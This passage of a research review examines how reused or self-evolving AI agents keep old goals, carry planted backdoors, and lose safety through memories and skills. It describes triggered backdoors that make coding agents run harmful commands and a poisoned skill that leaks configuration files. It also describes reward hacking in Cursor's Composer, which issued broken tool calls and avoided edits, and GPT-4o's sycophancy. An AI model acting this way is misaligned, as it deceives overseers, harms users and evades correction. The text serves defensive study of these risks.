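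Engineers may also want to reuse a policy that was trained without regard to safety. Tomilin and colleagues tested this on the hardest versions of four tasks. They first trained a policy for 250 million steps with PPO, which ignored cost. Safe-learning methods then started from that policy's parameters and had another 250 million steps to bring the cost under a limit of 25 per episode. For comparison, the same methods also trained from scratch with the limit for all 500 million steps.

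The new limit was the only change between the two halves; the robot and its surroundings stayed the same. The table also shows the cost of a PPO policy trained for the full budget, as a rough guide to how unsafe the starting policies were.

| Task | Cost of PPO without a limit | Result of starting from an unconstrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal: reach goals among hazards | 193 | No better than training from scratch |
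| Reacher Reach: move an arm to a target around hazards | 106 | All methods but one exceeded the limit |
| Humanoid Height: move forward under a low ceiling | 54 | No benefit |
| Walker Pathway: walk without stepping on hazards | 37 | Better than training from scratch |

Reusing a prior policy was clearly harmful on Reacher Reach. Only FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, stayed within the cost limit. Several other methods had met the limit when trained from scratch, including PPO-Lag with a cost of 23.1 and P3O with 20.8. Half the budget was apparently not enough for them to unlearn the arm's unsafe behavior.

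On Walker Pathway, training from scratch made the robot too cautious. PPO-Lag had a cost of only 14.8 but earned less than a fifth of the unconstrained policy's reward. Robots that started from an unconstrained policy made better use of the permitted cost. The unconstrained policy also came closest to meeting the cost limit on this task, so the robots may have had less to unlearn, but four tasks are too few to confirm that pattern.

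Tomilin and colleagues always split the budget in half, so the experiment does not show whether more time for safe training would have helped the arm on Reacher Reach. They also tested another form of reuse, in which each method trained with the limit on an easy, then a medium and then the hardest version of the task, with a third of the budget for each. This improved performance on Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, and for all methods but one on Reacher Reach. Policies already trained under a limit were therefore useful on more tasks than policies trained without one, although the easier versions may have helped too.

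The benchmark results are also a reason to doubt fixed penalties like the one in Safe EWC. When PPO was trained from scratch with cost subtracted from reward, it met the limit on 88 per cent of easy tasks, 38 per cent of medium tasks and 25 per cent of hard tasks. PPO-Lag, which adjusts the penalty as it learns, met the limit on every medium and hard task, though often with a low reward.

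## Which old goals and hidden faults survive retraining?

Besides erasing safe behaviour, retraining can fail to remove unwanted behaviour. An agent may still pursue its old goal whenever that goal reappears. A policy from another developer may contain a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In both cases, the retraining data may contain no situations that bring out the unwanted behaviour, so retraining does not correct it.

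### An old goal in a new maze

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object in a maze of 8 by 8 cells. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, and it was red, blue or black. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other step gave a reward of −0.1. Twelve agents each learned to find one object over 3 million steps. Brown and Young then fine-tuned copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red and black objects, which produced 96 more agents.

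They tested all 108 agents, with learning switched off, in mazes that held two objects. There were 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had met in training, and each agent played 100 episodes per pair. Since training had never rewarded one object over another in the same maze, the choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score $v$ for each agent and assumed that the agent reaches object A before object B with probability

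$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}.$$

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. In 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. (This figure also covers 190 agents that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.) The agents therefore behaved as if they had fairly consistent goals, even in situations they had not been trained for.

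The agents' goals depended on their whole training history. An agent that had learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the old goal also interfered with learning the new one. Compared with an agent trained only on the red cross, one that had first learned to find a red diamond favoured red objects more strongly but crosses much less.

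Unlike in negative transfer, the agent here can do well at its new task. Some agents' reward did not drop when the goal changed, because the new object had a feature they were already pursuing. An engineer watching the reward would think the reuse had worked ideally and would have no sign that the agent had learned little about the new goal.

### Why retraining leaves the old goal in place

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. In outline, every feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training on an object raises the weights of its features until the object's value reaches a ceiling $m$. If all features are equally easy to learn, each of the object's two features gains

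$$\frac{m - v}{2},$$

where $v$ is the value the object already had when that stage of training began. The weights of all other features stay the same.

The table works this out for $m = 1$, with all weights starting at zero.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross | Value of old object | Value of red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | none | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
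| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

In the second row, the old goal keeps its full value because the red cross shares no features with it. In the third, the red cross starts with a value of 0.5 because it is red, so training stops after adding only 0.25 to each of its features. This also raises the old object's value, because it is red too. If a maze contains both objects and the agent reaches at least one, it would go to the old one first 56 per cent of the time, although the latest training rewarded only the new one.

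In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Shapes generally influenced what the real agents pursued more than colours did. Crosses had the most influence, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least. The full model correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 88 per cent of clear-cut pairs, compared with 77 per cent for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87 per cent for one that ignored the order of the stages. The agents' preferences therefore depended a good deal on what they had trained on, but little on the order, except when goals shared a feature.

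In the experiments above, the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so the agent never lost reward by pursuing the old one. In the model, if an unrewarded object is also present, training reduces the weights of that object's features. Retraining with the old object present but unrewarded should therefore weaken the old goal, provided that the engineer knows what that goal was.

These results come from a toy setting. Brown and Young used one network design, one algorithm and one random seed per agent, and the mazes had no hazards. The model also assumes that a goal is a sum of separate features, which is natural for coloured shapes but may not be for the goals of a robot or a language model. Every stage lasted 3 million steps, so the study does not show whether more of the old goal would survive a shorter second stage.

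### How a wrong goal can pass the test

An agent can also learn the wrong goal within a single stage of training, if the wrong goal and the right one nearly always require the same behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that its designer did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that learns the proxy goal of going to that corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese.

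Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of the training mazes, and training stops once the average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. A mouse that always takes the shortest path to the corner gets the best possible score in the other 99 per cent. Even if it scores 0 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, it loses at most $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$ on average, so it meets the stopping condition. If people then use it in mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, its score may fall to nearly 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of training mazes where the two goals differ is no larger than the permitted shortfall, some policy that pursues the proxy goal will meet the stopping condition.

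The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but not that training will produce one. It matters for reuse because a short training budget usually means a larger shortfall. An old policy that already pursues a suitable proxy goal might also pass before any retraining, which would give a team short of time little reason to train it further. This last point is an inference, since the mice in these experiments all learned from scratch.

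### Training on the worst case

The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose is to train for the lowest worst-case regret instead of the highest average score. The regret of policy $\pi$ in maze $\theta$ is the gap between its expected return and the best possible return in that maze:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi';\theta) - J(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret over all mazes is as small as possible, or $\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta)$. The corner-seeking mouse does badly by this standard however rare the awkward mazes are, because its regret is close to 1 in at least one of them. An ideal mouse that can see the whole maze has a regret of 0 in every maze. A policy within 0.02 of that ideal has a regret of at most 0.02 in every maze, and therefore on any mixture of mazes it meets later.

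This guarantee covers only mazes from the set used to define the worst case. Designers must also be able to generate mazes that separate the goals, and the reward must be correct in them. An engineer who reuses a policy because target data is scarce may not be able to do this.

In practice, algorithms approximate minimax regret by storing and replaying the training levels where the agent's regret seems highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such algorithms with ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, in three small worlds. In the first, cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent used keys to open chests and could learn to collect more keys than it needed.

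With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds unless about 10 per cent of the levels separated the two goals. In the dish world, 1 per cent was enough. The mice that learned the wrong goal were still competent, and in the corner world, for example, they reliably reached the corner. The regret-based algorithms all learned the right goal in the corner world with 1 per cent of such levels, and some did so with less.

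The regret-based algorithms were less reliable in the key world. Calculating regret requires the best possible return on each level, which the practical versions estimated from the highest return seen so far. On levels with few chests, the mouse rarely got a high return by chance, so the estimate was poor. One of the algorithms then did worse than ordinary training.

The study is unusual in varying the amount of training. In the dish world, when only 0.1 per cent of levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, ordinary training still led to the wrong goal after 200 million steps, but the mouse gradually learned the right one as training continued. When such levels were even rarer, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match the results most of the regret-based algorithms achieved in 200 million. These longer tests used only three runs per setting.

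In the two cheese worlds, regret-based training took about 80 minutes per run on one graphics chip, compared with 40 for ordinary training with the same number of learning steps. Doubling the training time is a serious burden for a team short of compute, but switching to regret-based training helped more than a sevenfold increase in ordinary training.

### Faults in borrowed policies

Proxy goals arise by accident, but an attacker plants a backdoor deliberately and can make the policy perform well in every test that lacks the trigger. Several studies show that a backdoor can enter through any borrowed part of the training process, including the policy itself.

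Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, examined borrowed datasets by training agents on data tampered with to make them perform worse when a trigger appeared. They used nine offline algorithms, for three simulated robots and a lane-keeping car. Without the trigger, the agents performed only 3.4 per cent worse on average than agents trained on clean data. When the trigger appeared for 20 time steps, the average return fell by 47 to 65 per cent, depending on the task.

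BACKDOORL, an attack published in 2021, assumes that a user hands the whole training job to someone else, which is close to reusing a stranger's finished policy. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which the user borrows only an opponent to train the new agent against. In the video game Boxing, this attack's trigger worked in 91.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 93.6 per cent for BACKDOORL's. The opponent's parameters never enter the new policy, so an engineer who inspected only the starting policy would miss the source of the fault.

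Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, studied borrowed world models, learned simulators that predict the result of each action. The user trains a new controller inside the simulator, entirely on clean data. A simulated walking robot whose controller was trained in a faulty world model earned a return of 961 normally and 42 with the trigger in view. With a clean world model, the same trigger made no difference, so the odd image alone does not explain the drop.

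In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents built on two open language models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. A coding agent works through a harness, software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. The faulty agents responded to the trigger by issuing a harmful command, which the harness ran with the user's permissions.

### What clean retraining removed

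Each of these studies then retrained the faulty system without the trigger.

| Study | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Clean data, for a tenth of the original training | Return with the trigger changed by between −0.9 and +8.1 per cent |
| Liu and colleagues | 128,000 more steps against normal opponents, in the game Surround | Trigger success fell from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent |
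| Riaño and colleagues | Moderate fine-tuning of the walker's world model on clean data | Return of 17 with the trigger and 952 without |
| Syros and colleagues, smaller model | 12 steps of reinforcement learning | Trigger success went from 94.8 to 96.2 per cent |
| Syros and colleagues, larger model | 22 steps of reinforcement learning | Trigger success went from 84.1 to 83.8 per cent |

The coding result is weaker evidence about defence than it looks, because the further training was short and was part of Syros and colleagues' attack, meant to restore coding ability that the models had lost. On one coding benchmark, the smaller model scored 35.6 per cent after this training, compared with 31.0 for the clean original, so a user choosing by score would have preferred the faulty model.

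Clean fine-tuning usually continues a task that the policy already does well, so it tends to change the parameters only slightly. This may be why a backdoor can survive retraining even though safe behaviour can be lost, as it was on the changed frozen lake.

If that explanation is right, moving the parameters further should remove the fault but also do some damage. Riaño and colleagues tested this by varying how aggressively they fine-tuned the walker's world model and how much clean data they used. The most aggressive setting removed the fault, since the return was nearly the same with the trigger (648) as without it (670), but it also lowered the robot's normal return by about 30 per cent. With little clean data, the same setting ruined normal performance almost completely, even when the world model had been clean to begin with. A shortage of data therefore makes repair harder, as well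 as making reuse more attractive.

More specialised repairs also had mixed results. One method disables the parts of a network that look suspicious. At one setting, it stopped the walker from making the attacker's chosen movement, but the walker's return was only 22 with the trigger, compared with 920 without it. An engineer who checked only for that movement would have thought the repair had worked. For a simulated robot arm, four kinds of repair left success with the trigger at 10 per cent or less, except where the repair was severe enough to wreck normal control too.

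### What a team with little compute can do

Looking for a fault takes fewer resources than removing it, but existing detectors are unreliable. Gong and colleagues tried two common methods for detecting tampered examples. On a scale where 1 means finding every tampered example with no false alarms, the methods' average scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.34 across the four tasks. Riaño and colleagues applied checks a careful user might run on a world model, such as measuring prediction error on clean data. Three of their four faulty models fell within the normal range of seven clean ones.

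Riaño and colleagues had more success with a test that runs while the controller is in use. It blends the current camera image with eight others and checks whether the controller's reaction stays unusually constant. The test perfectly separated images containing one kind of trigger from normal images, but it needs nine rounds of planning for every action. A version that needed less computation worked equally well until they altered the fault, then did no better than chance. Even with a perfect detector, the controller would still need a safe action to take next, because a moving robot can't simply go without one.

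Checking a policy's provenance, meaning where it came from and who trained it, takes almost no compute. Syros and colleagues recommend this for coding models, along with screening their behaviour, isolating them from the rest of the computer and giving them only the tools they need. They did not test how well any of these measures work, but one of their results shows how screening could fail. They made a fault that depended on the harness, and in the larger model its trigger worked 95 per cent of the time in one harness and never in another. A team should therefore screen a model in the same setup in which it will use it. The team also has to check the provenance of the policy's datasets, training partners and simulators, since an honest developer may have borrowed one that had been tampered with.

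Training a new policy from scratch discards every inherited parameter, but it also gives up the savings that made reuse attractive, which for a system like AlphaStar would be millions of dollars. The agents that Gong and colleagues studied had themselves learned from scratch on tampered data, so a team that starts again with the same dataset or the same training partner could reproduce the fault.

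If a team lacks the resources to train a new policy or aggressively repair the old one, limiting what the agent can do seems a better use of a small budget than brief clean fine-tuning. Such limits can reduce the harm from a fault that nobody has found. Liu and colleagues suggest other defences, including anomaly detection and methods with mathematical guarantees, but they leave testing these against faults introduced by a borrowed partner to future work.

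## What happens when deployed language-model agents learn from their own use?

In the experiments so far, researchers decided when to retrain a policy and on what. Some language-model agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser, now change their own memory, instructions, tools or parameters from experience as they work. These are called self-evolving agents. Developers keep retraining other systems on what users do. In both cases, behaviour that worked on one task carries over to tasks that nobody had in mind when the agent learned it.

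### A policy written in words

Most self-evolving agents leave the model's parameters alone. After a task, the agent writes a note about what worked and stores it. When a new task arrives, the software looks up the most relevant notes and adds them to the model's input. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this as

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)]),$$

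where $x$ is the new task, $M(x)$ the retrieved notes, $\theta$ the fixed parameters and $y$ what the agent does. A new note can change what the agent does on the same task, so in practice the agent has a new policy. On the frozen lake, the whole of the old policy would fit in one note: "down, down, right, down, right, right". An agent that followed this note on the changed lake would fall into the new hole, just as if an engineer had copied the old policy's parameters.

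A skill is a longer note that saves a procedure for a recurring job, sometimes with code. A collection of skills works much like a policy library, but the agent usually picks a skill because its description resembles the new task, without measuring how well the skill works there. The robot in Fernández and Veloso's office did measure this for its saved policies.

Unlike that robot, which improved its policy by maximising a return, many note-writing agents do not explicitly optimise anything. The model reads the record of an attempt, perhaps with a label showing whether it succeeded, and writes down what seems to be the lesson. An engineer therefore has no reward formula from which to subtract a penalty for violations.

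Fixed parameters also make it easy to restore the original agent by deleting every note. Removing the effects of a single bad note is harder, since the agent may already have summarised it in other notes or built it into a skill. A survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), found little evidence on how to repair these summaries and skills. Notes can also cause a kind of forgetting. According to *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), new memories can push out or compete with older ones that the agent still needs.

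Developers choose this form of learning partly because they can't retrain the model. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, note that it is popular for agents that use a company's model over the internet and can't access its parameters. Using notes also saves the compute needed for retraining. The studies of memory and skills below assume these limits. Some vary how much experience the agent stores or retrieves, but none varies the compute available for retraining.

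### Harmless practice weakens refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open language model. The agent practised on a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and distilled its attempts into written strategies. The researchers asked it to write harmful programs, both before the practice and with the strategies in its input. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor did what the attacker wanted, so the rise in attack success understates the fall in refusals.

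Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently lowered attack success to 13.1 per cent and raised refusals to 66.9 per cent. The agent was still far less cautious than before it had any memories.

One possible explanation is that the strategies simply made the input longer, which might distract a model from its safety instructions. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a study published in April 2026. Their agents, built on seven models, gathered experience only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. With a fixed set of memories, attack success rose for every model on all three safety benchmarks, by 6 to 14 percentage points on the browser benchmark BrowserART and by 2 to 12 points on the other two.

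For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows attack success on BrowserART for agents that kept adding memories as they worked.

| Model | No memories | Memories from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
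| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Longer input had little effect, so most of the change must come from the content of the memories. Retrieving more memories at once also made GPT-4o less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

Attack success rose early and then stayed high. None of the models returned to its original level of safety, and in longer runs of up to 800 steps, safety continued to decline. The lack of recovery is unsurprising, because every stored experience came from a task where acting was the right choice, so the memory contained no examples of when to refuse. Similarly, training on the changed lake gave the agent no experience of the old hole.

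Zhao and colleagues then examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Often the memory contained a general routine, such as opening something and putting an object inside, or an action that is dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting a flame. But in 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases, depending on the model, the agent had mainly learned from the memory how to format its commands correctly, and had previously been safe partly because it couldn't do so.

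Experience may make agents more willing to do harm, or it may only make them better at all tasks, including harmful ones. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that willingness changes too. The researchers gave harmless skills to agents built on five models and ran each request with and without the skills. Success on harmless tasks rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points, and so did the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action.

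In paired runs, skills turned 50 of 151 safe runs unsafe and 11 of 165 unsafe runs safe. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent took an unsafe action but did not finish the harmful task. Getting better at finishing harmful tasks can't explain those 24 runs, although getting better at using tools might. The fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured is more direct evidence that agents became more willing to attempt harmful tasks, because refusing takes no skill with tools.

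Agents were also more likely to act unsafely when the skills were relevant to the request. They did so on 53.4 per cent of harmful requests with matched skills, 43.4 per cent with random skills and 39.1 per cent with unrelated text of the same length. Refining the skills for 100 steps using feedback from harmless tasks raised success on those tasks by another 9.6 points, but it also raised unsafe actions by 4.9 points. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in unsafe actions.

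Keeping records of refusals in memory can limit the damage. When Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the experience and stored the agent's refusals, attack success rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. When the memory instead held successful runs of harmful tasks, attack success kept rising.

### Lessons applied in the wrong place

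An agent's memories can cause harm even when nobody asks for anything harmful. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past actions and the ratings customers gave, and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It then associated refunds with high ratings, and its safety collapsed. This resembles reward hacking, although no algorithm was maximising the rating. One simulation with ten test queries cannot show how often such sudden changes occur.

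In a larger test, the researchers wrote the memories for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, the memories described past patients who had responded well to reassurance, so the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Several leading models followed the misleading pattern in more than 60 per cent of cases, while no model did so without the memories. Because the researchers designed these memories to mislead, the figure measures how susceptible the models are, not how often real records would mislead them.

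A saved tool can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent writes a program to unpack archive files and saves it. The program works on ordinary archives, but in a later task it may be given a malicious archive whose file paths make it overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across 25 cases of this kind, agents built on eight models acted unsafely on the second, riskier task 65.5 per cent of the time on average. In some cases the tool was flawed, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the checks that the new task required.

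Memory can also lead an agent to use one person's information when helping another. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, describe a medical office assistant that answers one diabetic patient's question with details from another patient's record. To test whether such errors become more common as memory grows, they first ran an email assistant on a real mailbox from the months before the collapse of Enron, an American energy company. Violations accumulated with or without memory, because the emails became more numerous and their subjects more sensitive.

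The researchers therefore kept the test questions fixed and varied only the amount of stored history. For memory systems that searched widely through old records, the rate of violations caused by memory climbed to between 0.3 and 0.5 in two simulated offices. The rate for a system that favoured recent records mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Shuffling the history changed some rates but did not remove the trend, so the main cause was the amount of content, not its order.

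Those rates come from questions chosen because they had produced violations before. They also count only cases in which the agent was unsafe with memory and safe without it, so they leave out any harm that memory prevented. The upward trend is better evidence than the rates themselves, and it also appeared with randomly chosen questions, though at lower rates.

An attacker can exploit the same process. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard scripts on a fresh copy of the project, and the agent installs the leaking script again. This resembles the backdoors in borrowed policies, except that the harmful procedure is stored in a readable file and an ordinary request triggers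 it.

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods, all running on the same language model. Each agent went through nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, then three harmless tasks in a new session where only its saved skills carried over. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them did harm in the new session. The researchers had kept only attack patterns that worked in trial runs, so the results show that the failure can occur in many systems but don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

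### SEABench and the failures its search left out

Das and colleagues' SEABench benchmark tests whether ordinary requests can lead an agent to change itself in unsafe ways. The agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 task sequences, the agent first works through tasks that encourage it to be faster, more thorough or more consistent. It can respond by changing one part of itself: its standing instructions, its way of handling memory, or its tools and skills. The researchers then stop further changes and give it new tasks that test safety, all of which can be completed safely.

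During the first stage, the agent gets feedback on whether it completed each task but not on whether it behaved safely. In constrained Markov decision process terms, it observes the reward but not the cost.

Das and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that had changed themselves completed 340 of 720 later tasks (47.2 per cent), compared with 257 (35.7 per cent) for paired agents that had not. But the changed agents failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, while the unchanged agents failed none.

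That zero is a result of how the researchers chose the tests. They began with tasks that the unchanged agent had completed safely, then rewrote each one up to five times, looking for a version on which the changed agent failed and the unchanged agent did not. Such a search can find a difference where none exists. Suppose two equally unsafe agents each fail any version of a task 30 per cent of the time, at random. The chance that the first fails and the second doesn't is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ for each version. Over six versions, the chance of finding at least one such case is

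$$1 - (1 - 0.21)^6 \approx 0.76.$$

Real failures are less random than this, and Das and colleagues also required a language-model judge to trace each failure to an earlier change. Even so, the comparison of 316 with 0 greatly exaggerates the effect of self-evolution.

A fairer comparison includes every version of a task that the search tried, even those it discarded. The changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2 per cent), and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24.3 per cent). Only the changed agent failed on 514 versions, and only the unchanged agent failed on 242. Self-evolution therefore seems to have raised the failure rate by about 8 percentage points, from an already high level. Even this may be an overestimate, since the search rewrote tasks to make the changed agent fail.

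The selected failures still show how harm arises. Tools and skills led to failures in 56 per cent of their tests, standing instructions in 39 per cent and memory in 37 per cent. The search treated all three alike, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates. In one case, an agent revised a tool that had hidden private details by default so that it hid them only on request. Changed instructions often failed because a rule meant for one job was applied to all future jobs and overrode an earlier safety instruction. In memory, the agent tended to lose the context that showed where a fact applied.

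### Safety can carry over as well

The agents in SEABench and in most of the memory experiments had little or no feedback about safety. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies an agent that does get such feedback. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning, so here the parameters do change. In one task, the agent must complete computing jobs with a limited number of calls to an outside service. Exceeding the limit earns more reward than any permitted strategy, but the agent can always complete the basic job within the rules.

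One version of the agent trained on task reward alone. Another lost 1 point from its reward for any episode that contained a violation. Let $V_s$ be the highest reward available with a violation and $V_c$ the highest without one. A penalty $\lambda$ makes the best permitted strategy more rewarding than the best violation only if

$$\lambda > V_s - V_c.$$

If breaking the rule gains 0.3, for example, any penalty above 0.3 removes the incentive. The penalty is fixed, as in Safe EWC, but the agent incurs it only once per episode, however many times it breaks the rule.

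With the restricted allowance, the untrained model completed the job without a violation in 72.9 per cent of attempts. Training on task reward alone cut this rate to 25.0 per cent, while training with the penalty raised it to 91.7 per cent. When Shen raised the allowance, the agent legitimately used the extra calls in 93.8 per cent of attempts, so it had not simply learned to avoid the outside service.

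Some of this caution carried over to tasks that the agent had never trained on:

- Agents trained only on software repair and test reports then had to allocate limited resources. The agent trained with the penalty committed profitable violations in 27.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 45.2 per cent for the agent trained without it.
- Agents trained on resource tasks then had to prepare releases while the rules on evidence and approval changed. Safe completion was 89.1 per cent with the penalty and 53.1 per cent without it, and both agents did all the required work.

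Both comparisons are with an agent trained on task reward alone, and that training had made violations more common on the training tasks. Part of each gap may therefore exist because the penalty prevented this increase, not because it improved on the original model. In another test, Shen replaced the overall allowance with a separate limit for each account. The agent trained with the penalty committed fewer profitable violations than both the reward-only agent and the original model, which is stronger evidence that it had learned something general about permissions.

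These results suggest that optimising an agent for useful work need not make it less safe. They do not show that notes and skills are safe to reuse, because Shen's agent learned through its parameters and had an automatic check that recorded every violation. An assistant handling someone's email has no such check. *SafeEvolve* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by having agents accumulate experience about safety, first in the software around the model and then in its parameters.

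Shen also varied the share of training tasks that rewarded breaking the rules. When only a quarter did, the agent's rate of profitable violations on the outside-service task was at first 18.8 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent when all of them did. But after 128 updates, the rate with a quarter had risen to 97.9 per cent. A small share of tasks that reward violations can therefore make them frequent if training goes on long enough, which matters for companies that train their agents continuously.

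### A new version every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how people respond to it. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their responses into rewards and updates the model's parameters. It then tests the updated model and releases it if the tests find no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

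Cursor trains this way mainly to avoid distribution shift. It can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but not the programmer. Training on real use removes the mismatch between simulation and real use, and because releases are fast, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. In a live comparison of versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

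Composer also learned two ways to get around its reward. One involved tool calls, the formatted instructions a model issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor used to discard examples with invalid calls from the training data, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. This probably happened because training made valid attempts that ended in failure less likely but didn't discourage broken calls, so their share grew. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

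The other problem was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This was harder to recognise because asking is often good, as when a request is unclear. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

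Cursor's tests before each release include CursorBench, its own coding benchmark. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether those tests missed the two problems or how many versions reached users before the fixes. They report results on usefulness and speed, but not on safety violations. Cursor did not compare the five-hour cycle with a slower one, so its account doesn't establish whether a slower cycle would have let it catch more problems.

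Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This argument is plausible for code, where people soon notice that a program is missing or broken, but much less convincing when users enjoy the faulty behaviour.

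### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

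OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. It saw cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

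Before release, OpenAI tested the model in several ways:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Hands-on use by experts | General behaviour | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
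| Live trial with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The live trial could not make up for this, because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings as the new reward. If people rate flattery highly in training, they will probably do so in a trial as well.

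The managers therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' impressions, and chose to release. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

The model's sycophancy went against OpenAI's existing Model Spec, a published description of how the company's models should behave. OpenAI had no measure to show when a model violated this constraint. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to have deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the intended ones.

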